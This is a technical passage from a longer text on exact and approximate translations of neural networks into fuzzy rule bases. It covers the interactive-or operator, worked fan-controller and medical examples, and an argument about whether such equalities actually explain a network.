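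They concluded that the equality, as originally stated, holds through training only if no two rules share a membership function, which excludes most fuzzy rule bases used in practice. They proposed keeping the centres on a grid instead. Training may move a grid line, and with it the membership function for a term such as "hot", but all the units on that line must move together and share the same width for that input.

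Jang replied that the original paper concerned only the "forward calculation", meaning a trained network's output for a given input. He agreed that training might break the equality for rules on a grid, and suggested giving each rule its own membership functions. The theorem still holds as a statement about functions, but the grid is only useful to people who impose it before training. If someone has already trained an ordinary radial basis network with 100 units and two inputs, an exact translation will have up to 200 linguistic terms, and the meaning of "hot" may vary slightly from rule to rule.

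A rule's conclusion can also differ from the network's output at that rule's centre. Suppose a controller has only two rules: if the temperature is about 20 °C, the fan speed is 20, and if it is about 30 °C, the fan speed is 80. The widths are 10 and the output is the weighted average. At exactly 30 °C the second rule fires at 1, but the first still fires at 0.37, so the fan runs at 64. Steele and Godjevac warned against reading an output weight as the independent conclusion of one rule for this reason. They proposed feeding each unit's centre back into the network and recording the output, which would give "about 30 °C, then about 64". This rule is correct at its centre, but it is no longer part of the exact translation, because averaging 64 with the other rule's conclusion would give the wrong output.

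Jang also listed several other models that are equivalent to radial basis networks under certain conditions. One is Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging nearby examples. The equality therefore allows a description in fuzzy rules, but that description is not the only natural one.

### A logistic unit as a single condition

A logistic unit with positive weights responds more strongly as its inputs grow, so it has no centre at which its response peaks. Jang and Sun had noted that S-shaped curves, being open on one side, suit concepts such as "very large" or "very negative". They suggested making a bell shape by multiplying two such curves or taking the difference between them. Benítez and colleagues instead used the logistic curve unchanged.

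Their theorem covers networks with one layer of logistic hidden units whose outputs are weighted sums of those units. For every pair of a hidden unit j and an output unit k, there is one rule:

- If bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ is A, then yₖ is vₖⱼ.

Here A is a fuzzy set on the number line whose membership function is the logistic function σ, and vₖⱼ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. The rule's firing strength is σ of the total, which is what the hidden unit computes. The network's output unit then combines these strengths using its weights, just as an additive fuzzy system combines them using its conclusions, so the network and the rules give the same output. If the output has a constant, one more rule with no conditions can supply it.

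The network mentioned earlier, with four inputs, five hidden units and three outputs, gives only 15 rules and three constants. Rules from the same hidden unit have the same condition, so one could also print them as five rules with three conclusions each.

Benítez and colleagues read the fuzzy set A as "greater than approximately 2.2", since σ(−2.2) is about 0.1, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2.2) is about 0.9. The number depends on a convention, because the curve never reaches 1 and someone must choose which degree of membership is close enough. If that degree were 0.95, the same set would be "greater than approximately 2.9".

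At this stage the rules are not much easier to read than the weights. Knowing that a weighted total of age and a blood value is greater than approximately 2.2 does not help a physician who has no name for that total. The condition has to be split into a separate condition for each input, as was done for the radial basis unit.

### The interactive-or

Splitting the condition requires an operator that gives the degree for a sum when it receives the degrees for the separate terms. Call it ∘. For any two numbers s and t, it must satisfy

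σ(s + t) = σ(s) ∘ σ(t)

Let a = σ(s) and b = σ(t). From a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) it follows that

a / (1 − a) = eˢ, and likewise b / (1 − b) = eᵗ

Multiplying the two ratios gives eˢ⁺ᵗ, which is the corresponding ratio for σ(s + t). So if d is the degree we are looking for,

d / (1 − d) = ab / [(1 − a)(1 − b)]

and solving for d gives

a ∘ b = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

Benítez and colleagues called this operator the interactive-or. For a = b = 0.9, it gives 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988. Each degree of 0.9 corresponds to a term of about 2.2, and σ(2.2 + 2.2) is also 0.988. For more than two terms, the product of all the degrees replaces ab, and the product of all their complements replaces (1 − a)(1 − b). The order of the terms makes no difference.

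To show that people do combine judgements in this way, Benítez and colleagues described an editor who has to decide on a paper after hearing from two referees. Suppose each referee rates the paper between 0 and 1:

| First referee | Second referee | Minimum | Maximum | Interactive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
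| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Two favourable reports strengthen each other, and so do two unfavourable ones. A referee who answers 0.5 has no influence, because 0.5 is the neutral value, just as 0 is for addition. Opposed reports pull against each other, and they cancel completely if they are equally far from 0.5. (A referee at 1 and another at 0 would leave the editor with 0 divided by 0. This cannot happen in a network, where σ never quite reaches either value.)

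The name is a little misleading. An "or" should never give less than its larger part and an "and" never more than its smaller part, but the interactive-or can do both, depending on which side of 0.5 the degrees lie. Ordinary fuzzy rules can express it all the same. Take a Takagi-Sugeno system with two rules and the product for "and":

- If the first referee likes the paper and the second referee likes it, then the verdict is 1.
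- If the first referee does not like the paper and the second does not like it, then the verdict is 0.

The two rules fire with strengths ab and (1 − a)(1 − b), and the average of their conclusions, weighted by these strengths, is exactly the interactive-or. When the referees disagree, both rules fire weakly, and the result is closer to the conclusion of the stronger one.

The same construction works for other invertible curves. To combine two degrees, it takes them back to the numbers that the curve f turned into those degrees, adds the numbers and applies f to the sum. Benítez and colleagues called this operator the f-dual of addition. If f is the logistic curve, the operator is the interactive-or. If f is the falling exponential e⁻ᵗ, it is the ordinary product, which is why "and" had to mean the product in the translation of radial basis units. In both cases, the shape of the unit determines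 the operator that joins the conditions.

*Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* (2004) used f-duality and the interactive-or to prove a similar equality for an enlarged version of the logistic network. The method does not carry over directly to ReLU units, because a unit's total input cannot be recovered from an output of zero, and because outputs can exceed 1, the maximum degree of membership.

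### How weights become thresholds

The interactive-or turns the condition on the total into a chain of conditions, one for each input, with degrees σ(wⱼ₁x₁), σ(wⱼ₂x₂) and so on. Each input's weight determines the linguistic term in its condition. If w is positive, "wx is greater than approximately 2.2" means the same as "x is greater than approximately 2.2 / w". A weight of 0.44 gives a threshold of 5, and 0.11 gives 20. If w is negative, dividing by it reverses the comparison, so a weight of −0.22 gives "x is less than approximately −10".

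A larger weight therefore brings the threshold closer to zero and makes the curve steeper. All these curves have degree 0.5 at x = 0. An input of zero adds nothing to the network's total, so its condition is neutral.

The bias adds one more degree to the chain, σ(b), which is the same for every case. A bias of zero gives a degree of 0.5, which does not change the result. A negative bias gives a degree below 0.5, so the other conditions have to hold more strongly before the rule fires.

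Here is a complete network for the fan. Let x₁ be the number of degrees above 20 °C and x₂ the number of percentage points above 50% humidity, both negative for rooms below those values. There are two hidden units:

z₁ = σ(0.44x₁ + 0.11x₂)

z₂ = σ(−0.22x₁ + 0.22x₂ − 1.1)

y = 60z₁ + 30z₂

For the first unit, the thresholds are 2.2 / 0.44 = 5 degrees and 2.2 / 0.11 = 20 points, which correspond to 25 °C and 70% humidity. For the second, they are −10 degrees and 10 points, or 10 °C and 60%, and its bias gives a constant degree of σ(−1.1) = 0.25. With one output, there are two rules:

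- If the temperature is greater than approximately 25 °C *i-or* the humidity is greater than approximately 70%, then the fan speed is 60.
- If the temperature is less than approximately 10 °C *i-or* the humidity is greater than approximately 60% *i-or* the constant 0.25, then the fan speed is 30.

A designer might have wanted the first rule for stuffy rooms and the second for cold, damp ones, where water condenses on the walls. Four rooms show how the rules behave:

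| Room | Above about 25 °C | Above about 70% | First rule fires at | Below about 10 °C | Above about 60% | Second rule fires at | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, 40% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 45.4 |
| 25 °C, 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 86.3 |
| 10 °C, 70% | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 35.9 |
| 20 °C, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 37.5 |

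The network gives the same speeds. In the first room, for example, x₁ is 5 and x₂ is −10, so z₁ = σ(2.2 − 1.1) = 0.75 and z₂ = σ(−1.1 − 2.2 − 1.1) = 0.01.

Two of the rows might surprise someone who had read only the rules. In the second room, the rule for cold, damp rooms fires at 0.90 even at 25 °C, because the high humidity outweighs the warmth. In the last room, which meets none of the stated thresholds, the first rule still fires at half strength, because the interactive-or switches a rule off only if some of its conditions count against it.

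### What the bias does to the wording

The constant 0.25 in the second rule is hard to put into words, but moving the bias into one of the other conditions removes it. Adding the bias to the humidity term gives 0.22x₂ − 1.1, which reaches 2.2 at x₂ = 15, so the rule becomes "less than approximately 10 °C *i-or* humidity greater than approximately 65%". Adding it to the temperature term instead gives "less than approximately 5 °C *i-or* humidity greater than approximately 60%". Both versions have the same firing strength as the original in every room. One could also split the bias between the two inputs in any proportion, so the network does not uniquely determine the thresholds in the rules.

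The choice of zero matters for the same reason. If the first unit received temperature and humidity in plain degrees Celsius and percent, it would need a bias of −14.3 to compute the same function. Its weights would stay the same, and so would its thresholds of 5 and 20. But those thresholds would now mean 5 °C and 20% humidity, and a constant of about 0.0000006 would make up for the difference.

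Sometimes the constant carries the whole distinction between two rules. In the "exactly one" network from the beginning, the two hidden units differ only in their biases, −5 and −15, and in the sign with which they count towards the output. All four input weights are 10, so the thresholds are all 0.22:

- If x₁ is greater than approximately 0.22 *i-or* x₂ is greater than approximately 0.22 *i-or* the constant 0.0067, then y is 1.
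- If x₁ is greater than approximately 0.22 *i-or* x₂ is greater than approximately 0.22 *i-or* the constant 0.0000003, then y is −1.

These rules reproduce the network exactly. If only x₁ is 1, the first rule fires at 0.993 and the second at 0.007. If both inputs are 1, both rules fire almost fully and cancel. But the two rules use identical linguistic terms and have opposite conclusions. To see that the network detects when exactly one input is 1, a reader has to work out how the effects of the constants 0.0067 and 0.0000003 differ, which amounts to doing the network's arithmetic.

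### Exact and approximate equality

Buckley, Hayashi and Czogala connected ordinary feedforward networks with fuzzy rules before Benítez and colleagues did. Their 1992 paper, *On the equivalence of neural networks and fuzzy expert systems*, proved that a fuzzy expert system can approximate any continuous, layered, feedforward network to any degree of accuracy, and that a network can likewise approximate any fuzzy expert system that has one block of rules. A journal version followed in 1993. "Equivalence" here means that for any error tolerance above zero, some rule base stays within it for every input. A smaller tolerance may require a different and larger rule base, and none of these rule bases has to match the network exactly.

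Hayashi and Buckley (1994), in *Approximations Between Fuzzy Expert Systems and Neural Networks*, described the earlier proof as more of an existence proof and explained how to construct the rules. They spread points evenly over the input space, where every input lies between 0 and 1, run the network on each point, and write a rule with the point as its condition and the network's output as its conclusion. For a new input, the system averages the conclusions of the rules whose points are nearest. Because the network is continuous, its output for the new input is close to its outputs at those points if the points are close enough together.

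This is a look-up table written as rules, and it grows quickly. With points 0.1 apart, two inputs need 121 rules, four need 14,641 and nine need about 2.4 billion. The spacing needed depends on the permitted error and on how steeply the network's output changes. By contrast, an exact translation of a network with nine inputs, five hidden units and two outputs has ten rules, plus a constant for each output.

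The fuzzy sets in the look-up table do not correspond to words either. An input of (0.2, 0.7) becomes a fuzzy set that contains the number 1 to degree 0.2 and the number 2 to degree 0.7, which just stores the two coordinates. Hayashi and Buckley wrote that these sets have "no physical meaning". They saw a practical use for a trained network as a fast substitute for a fuzzy expert system, but did not suggest replacing networks with such rules.

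The approximation theorem also has little to do with neural networks in particular. Buckley's *Approximation Paper* shows that fuzzy expert systems can approximate any continuous process, so the existence of such rules reveals nothing about how a network arrives at its outputs. An exact translation does depend on the network's units and weights, and it can change even when the outputs do not. For example, flipping the signs in the fan's first hidden unit, as in the "exactly one" network earlier, leaves the fan's speed unchanged in every room but replaces the first rule with a constant speed of 60 and a rule that subtracts up to 60 if the temperature is less than approximately 15 °C *i-or* the humidity is less than approximately 30%.

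## Whether an exact translation explains the network

Benítez and colleagues drew a conclusion about people from their theorem about functions. They offered the equality between logistic networks and fuzzy rules as an interpretation that would stop people from seeing networks as black boxes. Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, proved a similar equality for a different kind of rule base and used it to get knowledge out of networks. The reasoning behind such claims has three steps:

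1. The network and the rule base compute the same function.
2. People understand the rule base.
3. Therefore, people understand the network.

The theorems prove step 1 for the networks they cover. Step 2 is a claim about readers, so no theorem about functions can prove it. Step 3 needs checking too, because someone can understand every sentence in a description of a system without learning from it how the system behaves.

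### The width of a sepal

One rule that Benítez and colleagues published for the iris data contains the clause "sepal-width is not greater than approximately 137.5". The sepals in that data set are between 2.0 and 4.4 cm wide, so the clause seems to be true of every flower, and a reader would expect its degree of truth to be close to 1.

The formula gives a different answer, about 0.49 for a sepal 3 cm wide. A threshold of 137.5 corresponds to a weight of −2.2 / 137.5 = −0.016, which is negative because of the "not". The clause therefore holds to degree σ(−0.016 × 3) = σ(−0.048) ≈ 0.49.

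| Sepal width | Degree of the clause |
|---|---|
| 2.0 cm (the narrowest) | 0.492 |
| 3.0 cm | 0.488 |
| 4.4 cm (the widest) | 0.482 |
| 137.5 cm | 0.10 |

A sepal would have to be −137.5 cm wide to reach a membership degree of 0.9. The same membership function could therefore be labelled "less than approximately −137.5", which sounds false of every flower. Neither label suggests the actual degree of membership.

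This matters because the interactive-or, which joins the clauses, treats 0.5 as neutral. Suppose the rule's other clauses combine to 0.2. With the sepal clause at 0.49, the rule fires at 0.19. If the clause held to degree 0.95, the rule would fire at 0.83. A reader who takes the words literally would think the rule was strongly on when it is mostly off.

Experts can apparently make this mistake too. Castro, Mantas and Benítez, two of whom had also written the 1997 paper, remarked in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules* (2002) that the degree of this clause is "almost one".

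The remark "almost one" would be correct only if the clause included a large positive bias. The figure of 0.49 leaves out the hidden unit's bias, but the bias can also go inside the clause, as in the fan's second rule. A clause with a weight of −0.038 and a bias of 3.06 would have the same wording, because its degree would also fall to 0.1 at a width of 137.5 cm, but its degree at 3 cm would be 0.95. Even then, the degree would stay within half a percentage point of 0.95 for every flower in the data, so it would reflect the bias rather than the sepal's width.

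A reader who knows the convention can still use the clause. A threshold far outside an input's range means that the input has almost no influence on the rule, so sepal width hardly matters here. This conclusion is correct and useful, but the reader reaches it by treating 137.5 as a code for a small weight, and could have read the weight of −0.016 directly.

### Bringing the thresholds into range

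Castro and his co-authors wanted rules that suit the values an input can take, so they rescaled the domains of the linguistic terms and replaced the interactive-or with a new operator.

The operator had to change as well. Suppose we replace the sepal clause with "the sepal is narrow" and give "narrow" a sensible meaning, a logistic curve that falls from 0.9 at 2.0 cm to 0.1 at 4.4 cm. This curve is about 115 times steeper than the old one. If the interactive-or combined the new degrees, a sepal of 2.0 cm would add 2.2 to the hidden unit's total, whereas in the network it adds −0.03. To reproduce the network's output, the operator must divide this clause's contribution by about 115 and then correct for the shifted midpoint.

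Any exact repair of this kind makes the rule's wording more natural but hides how much a condition matters. The old rule expressed the small influence of sepal width through an absurd threshold. The new rule has a reasonable threshold and expresses that small influence through the operator instead, so readers can't tell from the words "if the sepal is narrow" that the condition has little influence.

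The 2002 paper includes rules for exclusive or, which is the "exactly one" function from the beginning, and for the breast cancer data. The breast cancer network has two hidden units and classifies 98.468% of 457 training cases correctly, which is 450 of them. Its translation consists of two rules with nine clauses each. Since the translation is exact, the rules get the same 450 cases right and make the same seven mistakes. That is a real advantage over the M-of-N rules of Towell and Shavlik, which mostly gave a different answer where the network was wrong. (Accuracy on training cases shows little about new tissue samples, but the equality holds for those too.)

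A pathologist trying to explain one of the seven mistakes would have to find 18 degrees of membership, combine them nine at a time with an unfamiliar operator, and then compare the two results. Each rule has only nine clauses, but all nine can affect the result for every sample, so the pathologist can't skip any of them. A crisp rule can be ruled out as soon as one of its conditions fails.

Castro and his co-authors also translated networks with two or more hidden layers by chaining rules, so that the outputs of one layer's rules become the inputs of the next layer's. A rule in the second layer then has conditions such as "the output of rule 4 is greater than approximately 1.3". The chain is as exact as the translation of a single layer, but the rules after the first layer depend on quantities that have no names outside the network. Named inputs such as "clump thickness" appear only in the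 first layer's rules.

### Rules about resemblance

A later method gives each rule fewer clauses by comparing the whole case with a stored pattern. In *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006) divided methods into those that give up accuracy to gain comprehension and those that describe the network exactly. They expected the exact methods to give the "same comprehension, but with other words", and they placed their own method in this group.

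It applies to networks that choose between two classes by the sign of their output h. The simplest exact rule base for such a network has two rules:

- If h is positive, then the class is +1.
- If h is negative, then the class is −1.

Mantas and colleagues proved that these rules always give the network's answer, and added that "the interpretability has not been improved". To apply the rules, one has to run the network and look at h. They therefore used the two rules only as a starting point:

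1. They replace the sharp step from negative to positive with a steep logistic curve σ(kh), where k is a large number such as 50. The weighted average of the two conclusions is then σ(kh) − σ(−kh), which has the same sign as h. The class is therefore right for any positive k, although the number itself equals +1 or −1 only in the limit as k grows.
2. They split the condition on h into one clause for each hidden unit and one for the output's constant. The operator that joins them is the interactive-or, under the name "symmetric sum".
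3. They express each hidden unit's total as a similarity. The unit's weights and bias form a list of numbers, or vector, w. The inputs, with a 1 added for the bias, form another, which they rescale to length 1. The unit's total is then the length of w times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

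Because step 3 rescales the inputs, the method needs a network trained on rescaled inputs. Rescaling an ordinary network's inputs after training would generally change its answers.

In their main example, Mantas and colleagues used a network to tell who has diabetes from eight measurements on each of 768 people. The network had two hidden units and classified 77.60% of the 576 training cases and 80.21% of the 192 test cases correctly. In outline, its rules classify a person as having diabetes if they resemble w₁ and do not resemble w₂, and as not having it by default. To interpret w₁ and w₂, Mantas and colleagues looked for large components in which the two differ. These are glucose concentration (12.8), body mass index (9.3) and family history (5.8) in w₁, and insulin (6) and age (−22.6) in w₂. They concluded that the network associates diabetes with high glucose, high body mass and a family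 history, and its absence with high insulin and youth. They called this knowledge "intuitively correct".

A physician could use a summary like this. But it comes from inspecting the weights, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary, and it uses "resembles" loosely. Under the published rule, a person's measurements resemble w₁ if their cosine with it is above about −0.2, meaning an angle of less than about 102 degrees. Even measurements at right angles to w₁, which have nothing in common with it, count as resembling it. The cut-off also depends on k, which has no counterpart in the network. Raising k from 50 to 500 would move the cut-off to about −0.3 without changing any diagnosis.

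The default is also arbitrary. It comes from the output's constant, which is −0.5. As with the small networks described earlier, we can flip the signs of a hidden unit's weights and adjust the output to compensate. If we do this to the unit with w₁, whose output weight is 1.975, the constant becomes −0.5 + 1.975 = 1.475. The network's output for each person stays the same, but the rules now make diabetes the default, unless the person resembles w₂ or the opposite of w₁. A physician who asked whether the network classifies people as healthy unless they show signs of disease would get a different answer from each set of rules.

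Mantas and colleagues also translated a network for exclusive or, with inputs of −1 and 1. Its output is +1 if the input resembles w₂ but not w₁. These two vectors are almost the same except in the bias component, so the rule seems close to a contradiction. By comparing the components, Mantas and colleagues worked out that the condition can hold only if x₁ is approximately −x₂. "The output is −1 except when x₁ is approximately equal to −x₂" is an excellent explanation of the network, but it doesn't mention similarity and doesn't appear in any of the rules.

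### One rule for every combination

Kolman and Margaliot's rule base has a more familiar form, a Mamdani-type model with ordinary "and", so a reader does not have to learn an operator like the interactive-or. They called it the all-permutations fuzzy rule base because it contains a rule for every combination of linguistic terms.

The equality depends on a convenient property of Gaussian membership functions. Take two linguistic terms for a number t, "about 1" and "about −1", with degrees

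p = exp(−(t − 1)² / 2) and q = exp(−(t + 1)² / 2)

Now take two rules: if t is about 1, then the output is 1, and if t is about −1, then the output is −1. Their weighted average is (p − q) / (p + q). When we expand the squares, p and q share the factor exp(−(t² + 1) / 2), which cancels, and the average becomes

(eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ) / (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) = tanh(t)

This is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that many networks use in their hidden units. At t = 0.5, for example, p is 0.882 and q is 0.325, so the average is 0.558 / 1.207 = 0.462, the value of tanh(0.5). The logistic curve, σ(t) = ½ + ½ tanh(t/2), is the same shape moved and rescaled, so logistic networks fit the scheme too.

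If the conclusion sets of a Mamdani system are all copies of one symmetrical shape, and the system scales each set by its rule's firing strength and adds the results, the centre of gravity is the average of the sets' peaks, weighted by firing strength. That is probably why Mantas and colleagues describe these rules as Takagi-Sugeno rules with constant conclusions.

With several hidden units, each rule has a condition for every unit. The fan network from the previous section has two. Let t₁ = 0.22x₁ + 0.055x₂ and t₂ = −0.11x₁ + 0.11x₂ − 0.55, which are half the totals of its hidden units. The fan's speed is then 45 + 30 tanh(t₁) + 15 tanh(t₂), and the rule base has four rules. The last column gives their firing strengths in the room at 25 °C and 40% humidity, where t₁ is 0.55 and t₂ is −2.2:

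| If t₁ is | and t₂ is | then the fan speed is | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | about 1 | 90 | 0.005 |
| about 1 | about −1 | 60 | 0.440 |
| about −1 | about 1 | 30 | 0.002 |
| about −1 | about −1 | 0 | 0.146 |

Each conclusion starts at 45 and adds or subtracts 30 and 15, according to the signs in the conditions. The weighted average of the conclusions is 45.4, the same speed the network gives.

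These rules are easier to work with than the earlier pair. In this room only two of them matter, and the one for 60 fires about three times as strongly as the one for 0, so the speed is about three-quarters of 60. The speed is always an average of the rules' conclusions, so a reader can also see at a glance that it never falls below 0 or rises above 90. Since the equality is exact, the same limits hold for the network in every possible room. This is the argument at its strongest, because the theorem guarantees that what a reader learns about the rule base is also true of the network.

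The conditions are harder to interpret. "t₁ is about 1" refers to a mixture of temperature and humidity, and a reader needs the hidden unit's weights to calculate the degree to which it holds. The number of rules is also a problem because it doubles with each hidden unit, so five units need 32 rules and 20 units need 1,048,576.

In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base*, Kolman and Margaliot (2007) applied the method to a network that recognises digits on a light-emitting diode (LED) display. They reported that it gave a "symbolic and comprehensible" description of what the network had learned. The task is a sensible check because anyone can see which bars of the display make up a 4 or a 7, and so judge whether the extracted knowledge is right. But it is a mild test of comprehensibility, because people who already know the answer can recognise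 it even in the kind of description that would teach them little about an unfamiliar task.

Their book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009) states that every standard network has an equivalent all-permutations rule base, and that inference from such a rule base gives the same outputs as a network. Converting rules into a network is useful to people who want to give it existing knowledge before training. In *Knowledge extraction from a class of support vector machines* (2011), Duenyas and Margaliot showed that the same kind of rule base is equivalent to certain support vector machines, classifiers that also store their knowledge as a long list of numbers, and illustrated this with two simple examples.

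### Two rules for any network

The objections so far all concern step 2, and a better translation could answer each of them. Step 3 has a different kind of problem. *For Which Activation Functions, Any Neural Network Is Equivalent to a Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy System* (Bede, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, 2025) proves an equality so general that it is hard to see how it could explain anything.

Take any network whose output f always lies between −B and B. Define a fuzzy set P to which each input belongs to degree (f + B) / 2B, which is always between 0 and 1. Two Takagi-Sugeno rules are then enough:

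- If the input is P, then the output is B.
- If the input is not P, then the output is −B.

The two degrees add up to 1, so the weighted average is

B × (f + B) / 2B − B × (B − f) / 2B = f

The rules therefore compute exactly what the network computes, whatever that is. For the fan, whose speed stays between 0 and 90, we can use those two numbers as the conclusions. Let a room "need a fast fan" to the degree that equals the network's output divided by 90:

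- If the room needs a fast fan, then the fan speed is 90.
- If the room does not need a fast fan, then the fan speed is 0.

At 25 °C and 40% humidity, the room needs a fast fan to degree 0.504, and 0.504 × 90 is 45.4. The only two rules are in plain English, have one condition each, and match the network in every room. But we learn nothing about the network from them, because the membership function contains the network itself, and we have to run it to find out whether a room needs a fast fan.

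Step 1 holds here, and in a sense so does step 2, since anyone can understand both sentences. But step 3 fails. Equality with a rule base of readable sentences is therefore not enough to explain a network. If it were, every network with a bounded output would already have an explanation, and the same explanation would work for all of them.

Bede and colleagues wanted to know which networks such systems can reproduce, and did not present the two rules as an explanation. Takagi-Sugeno systems with constant conclusions can reproduce all networks built from a given type of unit if, and only if, the unit's response is bounded. The response of a ReLU unit has no upper bound, so translating a ReLU network requires either a limited range of inputs or rules whose conclusions are linear formulas. With linear conclusions, 3n + 3 rules are enough for a network with n inputs, for example 30 rules for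 nine inputs, whether the network has two hidden units or a billion. Bede and colleagues wrote that translation into natural language does not necessarily provide a convincing explanation, although it may be a first step towards one.

Someone might object that the construction is a cheat, because no sensible person would accept the network itself as the meaning of a phrase. That is right, but the objection adds a requirement that the original argument does not contain. It is also hard to say where the cheating starts. Here are four exact translations of a network with nine inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, which has 221 weights and biases. Mantas and colleagues' rules match only its choice of class, and the counts of clauses leave out those for biases:

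| Translation | Rules | Clauses | Network parameters needed to evaluate one clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | 20 | 180 | 1 |
| Mantas and colleagues | 2 | 40 | 11 |
| Kolman and Margaliot | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 10 |
| Bede and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 221 |

Mantas and colleagues compared their method with the others by counting rules and clauses. Their method does well by that count, but the two rules of Bede and colleagues do even better, so a low count alone can't show that a rule base is easy to understand. Every translation has to reproduce the whole function, but they differ in whether the difficulty lies in the number of rules, the operator that joins the clauses or the meaning of the clauses.

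### What has to be added to equality

Step 3 holds only if readers can work out the degrees of membership from quantities they know, without running the network. They can do this for "the room is warmer than about 25 °C" but not for "the room needs a fast fan." "The person resembles w₁" is an intermediate case, because a physician could learn a pattern of eight measurements but would have to be told exactly what counts as resembling it.

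Readers must also be able to work out from the rules how the whole rule base behaves. A practical test is to give people the rules and a new case, and ask them what the output will be, or how it would change if one input changed. If they answer correctly for the rules, their answers are also correct for the network, including where the network is mistaken, because the two are equal. The sepal clause shows how people can fail this test even when they know every word. Whether they pass depends on the particular rules and readers, not on any of the equality theorems.

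That would be enough for someone who wants to know what a network will do. Someone who asks how it arrives at its output also needs the parts of the rule base to correspond to parts of the network. We can check this by removing a part. In a room at 25 °C and 70% humidity, the fan runs at 86.3. Deleting the second of the two interactive-or rules lowers the speed by 27, to 59.3, and so does cutting the second hidden unit out of the network. If we instead delete one of Kolman and Margaliot's four rules, no single hidden unit corresponds to the deleted rule, because every rule involves both units. And if we delete the rule about rooms that do not need a fast fan, the remaining rule sets the speed to 90 in every room.

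## Reading fuzzy rules from the weights of a network

An exact translation has to keep every weight, however small, and it can produce clauses about impossible values, such as sepals 137.5 cm wide. Other researchers in the 1990s settled for approximate rules. They converted each measurement into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", trained the network on those degrees, and then read rules from the larger weights, ignoring the rest. This is a form of decompositional extraction in which every input already has a word attached. If "petal length is high" has a large weight, that phrase can go straight into a rule, and "high" refers to lengths that petals actually have.

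Sankar Pal and Sushmita Mitra, at the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta, developed the fuzzy multilayer perceptron in this way. "Multilayer perceptron" is the usual name for networks with hidden layers like those described earlier. Nikola Kasabov, at the University of Otago in New Zealand, developed a network called FuNN. One objection to both approaches is that many small weights can together have more effect than a large one.

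### Turning a measurement into words

In *Multilayer perceptron, fuzzy sets, and classification*, Pal and Mitra (1992) described a network with fuzzy inputs and outputs. The inputs are degrees of membership in linguistic terms, and the outputs are degrees of membership in classes. Pal and Mitra tested the network on speech recognition.

Mitra and Kuncheva (1995), in *Improving classification performance using fuzzy MLP and two-level selective partitioning*, give the formulas. Each linguistic term has a centre c and a radius r. For a measurement x, let d = |x − c| / r. The degree of membership is then

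- 1 − 2d² if d is at most ½,
- 2(1 − d)² if d is between ½ and 1,
- 0 if d is greater than 1.

This gives a smooth hump that is 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway out and 0 at the radius.

The centre of "medium" is the average of all the measurements in the training data. The centre of "low" is the average of the measurements below that point, and the centre of "high" is the average of those above it. The radius of "low" or "high" is twice the distance from its centre to the centre of "medium". The radius of "medium" is a weighted average of the other two radii, multiplied by a constant that controls the overlap.

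Take an invented blood enzyme with values from 20 to 220 and an average of 60. Suppose the values below 60 average 40 and those above it average 100. The radii of "low" and "high" are then 40 and 80, and with a constant of 1 the radius of "medium" comes to 48. Here is what the network receives for five patients:

| Enzyme | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
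| 100 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are odd because a patient with a value of 180 has far more of the enzyme than most, yet "high" holds to degree 0. Mitra and Kuncheva fitted the terms to the region where most of the training cases lie and deliberately ignored outliers. That may be reasonable for classification, since the network can still learn what three zeros mean. But it is awkward for explanation, because the most extreme blood values are often the most alarming, and a rule that begins "if the enzyme is high" does not cover them.

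### Graded class labels

In ordinary training, a patient with disease A has the label 1 for A and 0 for every other disease. The fuzzy network can use graded labels instead. For each class, one measures how far the patient is from the class average, dividing the difference on each test by the standard deviation for that class, so that tests with a wide natural spread count for less. If z is the resulting distance, the label is

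1 / (1 + (z / a)ᵇ)

where a and b are positive constants that control how gradual the labels are. With a = b = 2, a patient at a distance of 1 from the average for disease A and 4 from the average for disease B gets the labels 0.8 and 0.2. Pal and Mitra also made the weight of each training error depend on these memberships.

Graded labels suit cases that lie between two classes, but they change what the network learns. The formula uses the patient's own diagnosis only through the class averages and standard deviations, so someone who has disease B but whose blood resembles that of a typical patient with A gets a label that favours A. A network that learned these labels perfectly would have learned the distance formula, and one could explain it without extracting any rules, by saying that patients closer to the average for A get higher scores for A. Real networks only approximate the formula,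 and the method also allows labels of 0 and 1, which Mitra and Kuncheva used for their artificial data.

### Answering "why" and asking for missing facts

*Fuzzy MLP based expert system for medical diagnosis* (Mitra, 1994) uses a fuzzy multilayer perceptron to diagnose hepatobiliary disorders (diseases of the liver, gall bladder and bile ducts). The system can justify a diagnosis with a rule and request missing test results. *Fuzzy multi-layer perceptron, inferencing and rule generation* (Mitra and Pal, 1995) describes the same abilities and adds a measure of confidence in each answer. These abilities all rely on the sizes of the trained weights.

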